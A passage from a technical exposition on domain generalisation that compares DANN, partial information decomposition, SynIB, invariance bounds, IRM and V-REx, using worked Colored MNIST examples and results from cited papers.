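Using the exclusive-or value itself as the representation avoids these problems. It equals 1 for half the images in each domain, because half the digits are high whatever their colour, so it does not reveal the domain. It also predicts every label. The table compares it with the alternatives on DANN's two losses. The label loss should be low and the domain loss high.

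| Representation contains | Pooled accuracy | Label loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Colour only | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Shape and colour separately | 100% | 0 | 0.325 |
| Exclusive-or value only | 100% | 0 | 0.693 |

The last row is best on both counts, so it wins for every positive weight on the domain loss. DANN's objective thus favours the right representation here, whereas on the original Colored MNIST it favoured a wrong one. Asking for a domain-agnostic representation does no harm in this example; the harm comes from dropping cues one at a time. (Keeping both cues is no guarantee either, because a representation can do that, hide the domain and still be wrong in a new one.)

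The example depends on the even split between high and low digits. If 70% of the digits were high in both domains, the label 1 would make up 34% of the red domain and 66% of the green one. The output of any perfect predictor would then be correlated with the domain, and DANN would penalise it. Class-conditional alignment would still allow the exclusive-or value, because it is constant within each class.

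Ordinary feature selection can make the same mistake even when the data are not divided into domains. A common filter scores each feature by its mutual information with the label and drops features with low scores. On the exclusive-or task, both cues score zero, so the filter drops both. In *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, Hailes and Musolesi replace the single score with three: the feature's information about the target, its contribution to synergy, and the redundant part of its information.

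### Partial information decomposition

These terms come from partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two cues carry about a label into a redundant part that either cue supplies, a part unique to each cue, and a synergistic part that only the two cues together supply. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy and redundancy with two letters. The information is synergistic if one letter is an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, and redundant if both contain the same plain message.

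For shape and colour, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(shape; label) = redundant + unique to shape

I(colour; label) = redundant + unique to colour

I(both; label) = redundant + unique to shape + unique to colour + synergistic

The equations have four unknowns and determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which is the joint information minus the two separate amounts. For Colored MNIST at a flip rate of 0.2, that difference is −0.07 bits. Calculating the individual parts requires defining one of them.

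A popular definition, due to Bertschinger and colleagues, starts with the unique part. The information unique to colour is the smallest amount that colour adds about the label, once shape is known, across all imaginary datasets that keep the real relationships between shape and label and between colour and label. The relationship between shape and colour can vary across these datasets. For the examples above, this definition gives the following parts, in bits.

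| Dataset | Redundant | Unique to shape | Unique to colour | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour copies shape | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Colored MNIST, flip rate 0.2 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.123 | 0.401 |
| Colored MNIST, flip rate 0.9 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.342 | 0.070 | 0.601 |
| Exclusive-or, even colours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shape has no unique information about the label in Colored MNIST. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, state that a cue has no unique information exactly when adding noise to the other cue can reproduce the first cue's relation to the label. At a colour flip rate of 0.2, inverting one colour in twelve at random makes colour agree with the label 75% of the time, just as shape does. Shape still adds 0.123 bits for someone who already knows the colour, and the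 decomposition counts this as synergy. Synergy therefore includes both the ordinary benefit of having a second cue and the exclusive-or case, where neither cue alone gives any information about the label.

A flip rate of 0.1 would give the same row as 0.9, because information depends on the strength of a relation, not its direction. One therefore cannot tell from the decomposition of a single domain that the relation between colour and label will reverse in another.

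### The lack of an agreed measure

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. The approaches disagree even in small cases. Griffith and Koch compared four measures of synergy, including their own. The next table gives their values for exclusive-or and for "and" (a label that is 1 only when both cues are 1), along with the values from the same formulas for Colored MNIST at a flip rate of 0.2.

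| Measure of synergy, in bits | Colored MNIST | "And" | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint information minus the sum of the parts | −0.066 | 0.189 | 1 |
| Loss from treating the cues as complementary | 0 | 0.104 | 1 |
| Joint information minus the better cue for each label | 0.123 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Griffith and Koch's measure | 0.123 | 0.27 to 0.5 | 1 |

All four measures give the same value for exclusive-or, but on Colored MNIST they differ even in sign. The measure in the second row comes closest to capturing the distinction that matters for combining cues, because it is zero whenever adding the log-odds is correct. But Griffith and Koch point to a case in which it slightly exceeds the total information, so it can't be a part of that total.

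Better mathematics is unlikely to fully resolve the disagreement. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that every decomposition must give up at least one of three properties that ordinary mutual information has: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and the information about a pair of targets equals the information about one of them plus the information about the other given the first.

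The problem gets worse with more cues. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems, each with three sources, that have identical parts under any decomposition of the usual lattice type but different total information. Photographs contain a large and unknown number of cues, so a figure for "the synergy" means little without its definition.

### Measuring how spurious a dataset is

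Halder and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's spuriousness by the unique information in its spurious cue. They reason that if the background contains information about the label that the object lacks, a model can predict the label better by using the background. Colored MNIST fits this account, because only colour has unique information about the label, and models trained with empirical risk minimisation rely on colour.

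Their main test uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They separated each bird from its background and used a neural network to sort the birds and the backgrounds into clusters. They then counted how often each pair of clusters occurred with each label and computed the four parts from these counts. The background had 0.167 bits of unique information and the bird had almost none. After they balanced the data so that all four combinations of bird and background were equally common, the background's unique information fell to 0.0001 bits, and a fine-tuned network's accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 29.75% to 86.60%.

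The direction is as predicted, but the numbers are less reliable. In the balanced data, the four parts add up to 0.035 bits. A network that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group must extract at least 1 − H(0.866) = 0.43 bits from the same pictures, so the clusters miss more than 90% of the available information.

The measure also fails to rank different datasets. In Dominoes, a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above a picture of a car or truck, and the task is to name the vehicle. In one version, the digit had 0.173 bits of unique information, slightly more than the background had in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy was 90.73%. In a more biased version, the estimate was still 0.246 bits after balancing, when the digit should carry no information about the vehicle, which suggests that the estimate is wrong.

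Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the data can greatly change the result of their measure, which indicates how readily a model will rely on a given cue. They also acknowledge that someone must first decide which features are spurious. This is a serious limitation here, because the methods in the last section were meant to identify the unstable cue.

### A shortcut added to an exclusive-or task

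Even if the training data contain synergy, a network may not learn it when something easier is available. Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, tested this with artificial data. Each example has two inputs of 64 numbers. Four numbers in each input encode a random bit, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits. The first input also has six numbers that follow the label during training, with a strength β that the experimenters set. At test time, these six numbers always take the form that went with label 0 during training. The remaining numbers in both inputs are noise.

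The network trained on only 300 examples. With ordinary training, its test accuracy fell to chance once β reached 0.6, because it had learned the shortcut, which gives nearly every test example the same label.

SynIB, short for Synergistic Information Bottleneck, adds a penalty to the usual loss. It rests on the fact that synergistic information disappears when either input is missing. Each training step goes as follows:

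1. Predict the label from both inputs and compute the usual loss.
2. Replace some of the numbers in one input with noise and predict again.
3. Penalise the network if the second prediction differs from 50%.
4. Do the same with the other input.

When noise replaces the bit, a network that relies on the shortcut stays confident and so incurs the penalty, whereas one that computes the exclusive-or becomes uncertain, as it should.

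The outcome depends on which numbers the noise replaces. In the "oracle" version, the experimenters used their knowledge of the data to replace exactly the numbers that encode the bits. In the learned version, a search found the smallest set of numbers that a predictor with only one input relied on, and the noise replaced the rest. In the random version, each number had a 40% chance of being replaced. These are the accuracies at β = 1, where the shortcut matches the training label perfectly.

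| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% |
| SynIB, random replacement | 68% |
| SynIB, learned replacement | 83% |
| SynIB, oracle replacement | 100% |

All four networks reached about 100% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. As with Colored MNIST in DomainBed, validation accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer the network that had learned the right rule.

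The penalty does not explain all of the gap between ordinary training and SynIB. The ordinary networks used a learning rate of 0.01 and the SynIB networks used 0.0003, their weight decay also differed, and each result averages only three runs. The three SynIB versions share their settings, so the increase from 68% to 100% shows how much depends on disturbing the right numbers. Only the oracle version solved the task completely, and it requires knowledge of where the cues are.

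A second experiment mixed different kinds of examples, with no false shortcut. In 45% of them only the first input revealed the label, in another 45% either input did, and in the remaining 10% the label was an exclusive-or of the two inputs. Ordinary training scored 94.4% overall but 50.1% on the exclusive-or examples, which shows that a high average can hide a loss of synergy. The model fitted the exclusive-or examples in the training set but learned nothing general from them, so the authors attribute the failure to memorising a scarce kind of example rather than to interference from the easy ones. With learned replacement, SynIB scored 98.3% overall and 88.6% on the exclusive-or examples.

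The gains on real data are smaller. Hateful Memes is a collection of captioned pictures in which the offence often comes from combining the words and the image. Kontras and colleagues examined the 26.5% of test examples that every single-input model got wrong. Ordinary training on both inputs classified 33.8% of these correctly, and the best version of SynIB classified 48.9% correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. In another task, they created irony by giving video clips of actors a contradictory soundtrack. SynIB detected irony better than ordinary training when it was rare, but somewhat worse when it was as common as a typical emotion.

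SynIB's penalty suits data in which a confident prediction from one cue indicates a shortcut, but in Colored MNIST a digit's shape alone justifies 75% confidence. If shape and colour were the two inputs, the penalty would push the network's confidence towards 50% whenever noise replaced either one. It would discourage reliance on shape, the stable cue, as well as colour, because it does not depend on whether a cue's relation to the label changes between domains.

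## Why a hidden domain does not guarantee correct answers

The exclusive-or value could hide the domain and still predict every label only because the two labels were equally common in both domains. When the label proportions differ between the domains, any classifier that uses a representation hiding the domain must make some errors, even when a simple rule on the raw images would make none.

### A label that needs both cues

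In another constructed variant of Colored MNIST, only high red digits have the label 1. High and low digits are equally common in each colour, but 10% of the digits are red in domain A and 90% in domain B. The label is therefore 1 for 5% of the images in A and 45% in B.

There is no label noise, and the rule "high and red" is right for every image in both domains. But the rule predicts 1 nine times as often in B as in A, so a domain-agnostic representation cannot support it. The proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier example with label shares of 50% and 90%:

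1. Because the representation hides the domain, the classifier predicts 1 for the same share q of the images in A and in B.
2. Only 5% of the images in A have the label 1, so the classifier is wrong on at least |q − 0.05| of them. In B it is wrong on at least |q − 0.45|.
3. Whatever q is, these two amounts add up to at least 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

The true minimum is higher still, because this argument is based only on how often the classifier predicts 1, not on which images it predicts 1 for. There are 16 possible rules for assigning a prediction of 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations of shape and colour. Each red combination makes up 5% of A and 45% of B, and each green one makes up 45% of A and 5% of B. A rule therefore predicts 1 equally often in both domains only if it predicts 1 for as many red combinations as green ones, which is true of six of the 16 rules.

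| The rule predicts 1 for | Error in A | Error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| High digits | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| High red and low green digits | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| All images | 95% | 55% | 150% |
| Low digits | 55% | 95% | 150% |
| High green and low red digits | 55% | 95% | 150% |

The errors add up to at least 0.50, even for rules that sometimes choose at random. To predict 1 for some high red digits without revealing the domain, a classifier must also predict 1 for an equal number of green digits. Those green digits all have the label 0, so the classifier makes a new error for every one it avoids. The best domain-agnostic representation is therefore no more accurate, on average, than a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts 0.

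DANN's penalty weight λ determines how much accuracy it gives up to hide the domain. If the representation is the output of the correct rule, the label loss is 0 and the domain loss is 0.574. If it is shape alone, the label loss is 0.347 and the domain loss is 0.693. Shape alone therefore does better on DANN's objective than the correct rule once λ exceeds about 2.9. Class-conditional alignment would allow the correct rule, as it did in the exclusive-or example.

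### A general lower bound

A trained network usually hides the domain only partly. Suppose the total variation distance between the two domains' representations is t. The classifier's rate of predicting 1 can then be at most t higher in B than in A, so the two domains' error rates add up to at least 0.40 − t. An error-free classifier therefore requires t to be at least 0.40.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a result of this kind for any task with two labels and a fixed labelling rule in each domain. They considered one labelled source domain and one unlabelled target. Their bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

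source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(representations))².

Here d(labels) compares how common each label is in the two domains, d(representations) compares the distributions of the representation, and the bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the representation distance. The proof uses the fact that further processing cannot increase the distance between two distributions. If the representations are similarly distributed in the two domains, the predicted labels must be too, so they cannot match the true labels in both domains unless the true labels are also similarly distributed.

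In the example with red and green digits, the squared label distance is 0.172, so the bound for a perfectly hidden domain is 0.086. This is much weaker than 0.40, but it also implies that when the label shares differ, a method that hides the domain and lowers the source error must eventually raise the target error.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN on pairs of digit collections: MNIST, USPS (digits from post) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On all four pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The bound gives reason to expect a decline, because the shares of the ten digits differ between the collections. Long training can also lower target accuracy for other reasons, and the plots do not show which reasons apply here.

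### When alignment swaps the classes

In the original Colored MNIST, the label shares are equal, so both lower bounds are zero. A colour-only representation hides the domain but still fails on the target, so equal label shares are evidently not enough to guarantee correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues give an example that isolates this failure. The source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, labelled 1 if they are above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, labelled 1 if they are below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 for everything between −½ and 1½ is right in both domains.

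If the representation adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two domains therefore add up to 1, and a classifier that learns the source perfectly gets every target example wrong.

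Colour has the same property in Colored MNIST. A rule that follows colour is wrong on 10% of the images in the training domain with flip rate 0.1 and on 90% in the target domain. The opposite rule swaps these error rates, and a constant answer is wrong half the time in both domains, so the two error rates sum to 1 in every case.

An upper bound from the same paper shows which quantity alignment leaves out:

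target error ≤ source error + distance between representations + difference between labelling rules.

The last term measures how much the probability of the label, given the representation, differs between the two domains. For colour, the source error is 0.1, the representation has the same distribution in both domains, and the probability that a red digit has the label 1 falls from 0.9 in the source to 0.1 in the target. The bound is therefore 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals the target error. Alignment reduces only the middle term, which is already zero, and measuring the last term requires labels from the target.

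### How lost information changes the labelling rule

The representation itself can create the difference between labelling rules. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) studied domains in which the same raw input always has the same label probabilities. They showed that these probabilities can differ between domains once a network discards part of the input. In the exclusive-or example, dropping colour made the relation between shape and label differ between domains. The same happens when only high red digits have the label 1. Without colour, a high digit has that label with probability 10% in A and 90% in B.

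Their bound on the target error contains a separate term for this loss. The term is zero if one can reconstruct the input from the representation, but then any domain that one can identify from the input can also be identified from the representation. In general, the size of the term depends on target labels, so a researcher training for a new domain cannot check it.

Johansson and colleagues also constructed a case in which a perfect domain-agnostic representation exists but no method can identify it. Each input is a point in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each coordinate alone is evenly spread in both domains, so it does not reveal the domain, and each predicts every source label. A rule learned from the vertical coordinate still works in the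 target, but one learned from the horizontal coordinate is always wrong. Unlabelled target points would not help to choose between them.

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of Colored MNIST with the same structure. In every training domain, images labelled 0 all have a red background and images labelled 1 all have a blue one. In the other domains the colours are reversed. The training data do not show whether the task is to recognise digits or colours.

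Johansson and colleagues also argue that equal distributions are often unnecessary, because a classifier only needs training data that contain every kind of input found in the target, in whatever proportions. To test this, they used MNIST as both source and target and removed more and more digit classes from the target. The source still covered every remaining digit, so ordinary training faced no difficulty, but DANN became steadily worse as the label proportions in source and target diverged. When the target was MNIST-M, in which the digits lie over random photographs, DANN helped while the proportions were similar but eventually did no better than ordinary training.

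They then kept DANN's representation and fitted a new classifier to labelled target images. The new classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels. So in this experiment, DANN's representation still contained the information about the digits, and the errors arose because a classifier fitted to the source did not suit the target.

### The trade-off with several training domains

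These results concern one source and one target. Phung, Le and colleagues (2021), in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, extended the lower bound to several training domains and a target that may be unavailable during training. With D as the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, they proved that

D(labels) ≤ √(training loss) + D(representations) + √(target loss),

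where both distances compare the pooled training domains with the target. If the label shares differ, the three terms on the right cannot all be small. A second version of the bound adds the distances between the training domains themselves. Alignment has a benefit too, since their theory also shows that bringing the training domains closer together makes the loss on a finite sample a better guide to the expected loss. They therefore expected a moderate amount of alignment to work best.

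One experiment used a Colored MNIST with seven training domains, whose flip rates ranged from 0.4 down to about 0.06, and two target domains. On the target with flip rate 0.3, which resembles the training domains, a moderate adversarial penalty improved accuracy and a strong one reduced it. On the target with flip rate 0.95, accuracy was highest with no penalty.

The trade-off bound cannot explain the second result, because both labels are equally common in every domain, which makes D(labels) zero. Phung and colleagues suggest instead that an unaligned representation covers a wider range, so it is more likely to overlap with a distant target. Another, simpler possibility is that training slightly favours keeping colour when the network has to drop either colour or shape, because colour agrees with the label 77% of the time and shape 75%, averaged over the seven training domains.

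They repeated the test on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. After training on photographs and cartoons, a small penalty raised accuracy on both paintings and sketches, and a larger one lowered it.

### Splitting the target error into four parts

A network that fails on a new domain may have lost the useful information, or it may have kept it and learned the wrong classifier. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, devised a way to tell these apart. It requires labelled images from the unseen domain, so it is a tool for diagnosis and not a training method. It has four steps:

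1. Measure the network's error on the training domains. This part is underfitting.
2. Keep the representation fixed, fit the best possible classifier to the unseen domain and measure its error there. Any increase over the training error is inseparability, which means that the representation mixes up the new domain's classes.
3. Fit a single classifier to the training and unseen domains together, and measure its error on the unseen domain. Any further increase is misalignment, which means that the classes are separable in each domain but no one classifier suits them all.
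4. Measure the original network's error on the unseen domain. Any remaining increase is classifier non-invariance, which means that a suitable common classifier existed but training found a different one.

The four parts add up to the error on the unseen domain. The next table applies the definitions to the original Colored MNIST, assuming each network makes the best use of its representation in training. The flip rates are 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 in the target. Values are in percentage points.

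| Representation contains | Underfitting | Inseparability | Misalignment | Classifier | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Colour only | 15 | −5 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Both | 15 | −5 | 15 | 65 | 90 |

(Inseparability is negative where the target is easier than the training domains: inverted colour is right 90% of the time there, against 85% for colour in training.)

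The last two networks give the same wrong answers for different reasons. If the representation contains only colour, even the best common classifier fails on the target, so a better method of training the classifier would not help. If it also contains shape, the best common classifier uses shape and reduces the target error to 25%. Dropping shape to hide the domain would leave the target error at 90% and prevent better classifier training from reducing it.

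### Hidden training domains and a visible new one

Galstyan and colleagues ran these measurements in 2021 on seven methods, including ERM, DANN, IRM and a version of CORAL. One of their two datasets was a modified Colored MNIST with three training domains, one validation domain and one test domain. For each domain they drew three random colours, one for each digit, where a "colour" is a list of 50 numbers. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within a domain, but the pairings of colour and digit don't carry over to other domains.

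All the methods, even ERM, made the three training domains indistinguishable. But with most methods the validation domain stayed easy to recognise, and the error there was usually above 0.8. The digits in the validation domain were still separable, so the errors came mostly from misalignment and classifier non-invariance. The networks had probably memorised which digit each training colour stands for. This hides the training domains, because every colour that stands for a given digit leads to the same features, but it doesn't cover new colours.

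The one exception was a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly the representation depends on the domain. With a weight close to 1, the penalty made all the domains indistinguishable, and the test error was 0.09, the same as the training error. At a weight of 0.1, the test error stayed above 0.7 throughout training. At weights well above 1, the representation collapsed and the network could no longer fit the training data. So domain-agnostic training can work on this dataset, but only if it also hides domains the network has never seen, which here required the HSIC penalty with a carefully chosen weight.

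### Hospital images

The other dataset, Camelyon17, contains 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and each hospital is a domain. Galstyan and colleagues chose it because tumours are equally common in the images from every hospital, so the bounds that depend on label shares do not apply.

Every training method made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the unseen ones as much as those used in training. This did not reduce errors, and how indistinguishable the hospitals became in a network did not correlate with its error on the unseen ones. Early in training, when the hospitals were still easy to recognise, most of the test hospital's error came from the classifier. As they became harder to distinguish, inseparability became the largest part of the error for the better networks, and it varied widely between runs.

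They therefore froze the representation of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained only a linear classifier on the hospital images.

| Training method | Representation | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Trained from scratch | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| ERM | Frozen | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| ERM without weight decay | Frozen | 0.097 | 0.070 |
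| IRM | Frozen | 0.147 | 0.081 |

Even plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM) cut the test error by about three quarters once the representation was frozen, although the frozen features made the hospitals easy to tell apart.

The comparison does not prove that hiding the hospitals caused the earlier errors. The frozen network had a different architecture and had learned from many additional photographs, and there was only one test hospital. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network with and without an alignment penalty would have been a cleaner test. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor representations is unclear.

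### Neither sufficient nor necessary

From these experiments they concluded that a domain-agnostic representation is neither sufficient nor necessary for good predictions on a new domain. In the original Colored MNIST, colour alone is domain-agnostic but predicts poorly on the new domain. The frozen network did well even though its features revealed the hospital. The rule "high and red" also shows, without any experimental uncertainty, that hiding the domain is unnecessary.

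Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assume that some stable features determine the label probabilities in every domain and that the training domains cover all values of these features. They prove that a classifier that is optimal in every domain exists if and only if the representation keeps all the information about the stable features. The representation may also keep other information, including information about the domain. In the example that needs both cues, the stable feature is the combination of shape and colour, so a representation meets the condition if it keeps both cues but not if it keeps only shape.

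A representation that contains the stable features and nothing else would be enough if paired with a classifier that is optimal on the training domains. But nobody can verify from a few training domains that a representation has this property, and an alignment penalty meant to produce it may remove stable features. Across five image datasets, Vuong and colleagues report average accuracies of 63.3% for ERM, 62.6% for DANN and 62.0% for class-conditional alignment. Their method, which aligns only images that receive similar predictions, averages 64.6%. These small gaps are consistent with the theory but don't show that lost stable features caused them.

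### When alignment does help

Class-conditional alignment means that the representation has the same distribution within each class across domains. If this also holds in the unseen target domain, a classifier using the representation is guaranteed to have the same error rate on each class in every domain. Galstyan and colleagues state the special case in which a classifier with no training errors also has no target errors. Overall alignment gives the same guarantee if some single classifier is also correct in all the domains.

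A method can enforce the equality only on the training domains. Ye and colleagues describe when it carries over to new ones. For each feature that helps predict the label, they compare how much its distribution within a class varies across the training domains with how much it varies across all domains. If small variation in training always means small variation everywhere, reducing it in training also limits the extra error on new domains. In the original Colored MNIST, the share of red digits within a class differs by 0.1 between the training domains and by up to 0.8 when the target domain is included. Shape does not vary. A method that allows a variation of 0.1 could therefore keep colour and fail badly, while one that allows none would keep only shape.

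Alignment is most likely to work when the label shares are equal and the unstable cue makes the domain easy to recognise while the stable cues do not. Moving from plain digits (MNIST) to digits over photographs (MNIST-M) comes close to this, because the background is a strong clue to the domain but is unrelated to the digit. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which training on MNIST alone gave a little over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, while methods that also used unlabelled MNIST-M images exceeded 80%.

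More recent tests suggest that it matters which images a method aligns. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a version of MNIST with both rotated and coloured digits, and increased the number of training domains while keeping the total number of training images fixed. With the weakest CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the most domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. They list no run without a penalty in this comparison, so it shows that strong alignment hurt accuracy but not whether weak alignment helped.

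Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on PACS does include that control. They used a network with several small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. Accuracy was 89.1% without alignment. It fell to 87.1% when they aligned every class across every pair of training domains, and to 87.0% when they aligned randomly chosen pairs. When they aligned a class across two domains mainly where the router sent both to the same expert, accuracy was 89.0%. It reached 90.9% only when they also trained the router to make confident and balanced choices. Selective alignment alone therefore avoided the loss but did not improve on the network without alignment.

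## Searching for a prediction rule that holds in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the features be more common in one domain than in another. It requires only that they have the same relation to the label everywhere, so that one final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. A representation may therefore reveal the domain and still be acceptable. Arjovsky and colleagues write the method as a search on two levels:

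min over φ and w of the sum of R^e(w ∘ φ) over the training domains, provided that w minimises R^e(w ∘ φ) in each domain e.

The outer level searches for a representation φ and a classifier w with a low total error. The inner level finds the best classifier for φ in each domain separately, and w has to match all of these classifiers.

With the usual losses, such as cross-entropy, the best classifier gives the probability of the label for each value of the representation. The proviso then becomes an equality:

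P(Y = 1 | φ(X) = h, domain 1) = P(Y = 1 | φ(X) = h, domain 2) for every value h that occurs in both domains.

DANN equalises P(φ(X)) across domains, and class-conditional alignment equalises P(φ(X) | Y). IRM equalises P(Y | φ(X)) instead, without constraining the distribution of the features.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a numerical example to show how finding a stable prediction rule differs from removing information about the domain. A cue X₁ has variance σ², which is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. The outcome Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and a second cue X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction from X₁ alone is Y = X₁ in both domains. The best prediction from both cues gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first domain and 20/21 in the second, so that rule changes between domains. A method that removes information about the domain would still penalise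 X₁, because its variance doubles.

### Which cues pass in Colored MNIST

The table gives the probability of the label 1 in each domain of the original Colored MNIST.

| What the representation shows | Flip rate 0.2 | Flip rate 0.1 | Target (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| High digit, red | 92.3% | 96.4% | 25.0% |
| High digit, green | 42.9% | 25.0% | 96.4% |

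Shape passes IRM's test because a high digit predicts the label equally well in both training domains. Red predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one domain and 90% in the other, so colour fails. A representation that includes both also fails, even though shape passes on its own, because IRM tests the representation as a whole.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced each Colored MNIST image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They proved that only two predictors are invariant, one that uses shape alone and one that gives the same answer for every image. Any two domains with different colour flip rates are enough to exclude all others. The shape predictor has the lower loss, so minimising the loss under IRM selects it.

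The result depends on how one measures error. If the loss only counted errors, the best classifier for colour would be "red means 1" in both training domains, so colour would pass. Shape and colour together would also pass, because the best rule follows colour for all four combinations in both domains. IRM would then compare representations by error alone and select colour, with 15% errors, over shape, with 25%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, but this difference changes the best classifier only under a loss that rewards well-judged confidence. Counting errors would rule out colour only if its flip rate were below one half in one training domain and above one half in another.

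### When only the pair passes

The results for shape and colour are swapped in the exclusive-or variant where one domain has mostly red digits and the other mostly green. Shape alone fails because its relation to the label reverses between the domains. Colour alone passes but is useless for predicting the label. Shape and colour together pass and predict every label, so IRM gives no reason to remove colour, even though colour reveals the domain.

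The contrast between IRM and domain-adversarial training is sharper for the rule "high and red". Domain-adversarial training has to give up this rule to hide the domain, whereas IRM allows the pair, which makes no errors.

Given enough data, ERM would also find the right rule in both examples, because that rule makes no mistakes in training. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point in the dialogue that closes their paper, where they argue that if some predictor has zero error in every domain, minimising training error is already a sensible way to find it. IRM does no harm in these examples, but it has no advantage over ERM.

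IRM's condition could do more if the data also contained an unreliable cue. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of shape and colour, flipped 25% of the time, and each image has a bright or dark background that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. ERM would rely on the background. Shape and colour together would satisfy IRM's condition with 75% accuracy, but adding the background would violate it, so the condition would keep the first two cues and exclude the third. It is less certain that a network would find this solution, since ordinary training in Kontras and colleagues' experiments learned a shortcut and missed the exclusive-or.

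### The gradient penalty

Training a large network directly on the two-level objective is impractical, because every change to the representation would require solving a new optimisation problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues derived a practical version, IRMv1, in three steps.

1. They replaced the proviso with a penalty for classifiers that are not the best in some domain. Measuring the distance between w and the domain's best classifier does not work. If the representation shrinks an unstable cue almost to nothing, the best classifier magnifies it again with an enormous weight, so the distance jumps just where the cue disappears.
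2. They used the slope of the domain's loss with respect to w instead. At the best w the slope is zero, and it changes smoothly nearby.
3. They fixed w at the number 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making its features smaller and w larger, without changing a single prediction.

The objective is then

min over φ of the sum over domains of R^e(φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w · φ) at w = 1)².

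Here φ outputs the log-odds of the label directly. The slope measures whether multiplying all the log-odds by a common factor would lower the loss in that domain. So IRMv1 penalises a network for being too confident in one domain or not confident enough in another.

In Colored MNIST, λ must be above about 62 before IRMv1's intended solution, a network that uses shape perfectly, does better on its objective than the ERM solution. The ERM solution uses both cues and has an average loss of 0.354 on the pooled data. It is too confident at a flip rate of 0.2, where the slope is 0.058, and too cautious at 0.1, where the slope is −0.058. Squared, these slopes are only about 0.0033 each. The intended solution has no penalty, but its loss is 0.562.

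### Risk extrapolation

David Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty in 2020, known as V-REx (variance risk extrapolation). As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it, the method penalises the variance of the training domains' losses:

min over f of the sum of R^e(f) + β · variance of R^e(f) across domains.

For Colored MNIST this leads to the same choice. The best colour-only predictor on the pooled data has a loss of 0.509 in one training domain and 0.336 in the other, while the shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.562 in both. V-REx would penalise the colour-only predictor even if it compared error rates instead of losses, because colour is wrong on 20% of the images in one domain and 10% in the other.

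But a method that equalises losses can reject a stable cue merely because hard cases are more common in one domain. When only high red digits have the label 1, half of the red digits and none of the green ones have that label in both domains. Colour alone therefore passes IRM's test, but V-REx penalises it because its loss is 0.069 in the domain with few red digits and 0.624 in the one with many. In DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training domains, V-REx scored 10.2% on the reversed-colour domain, the same as IRM.

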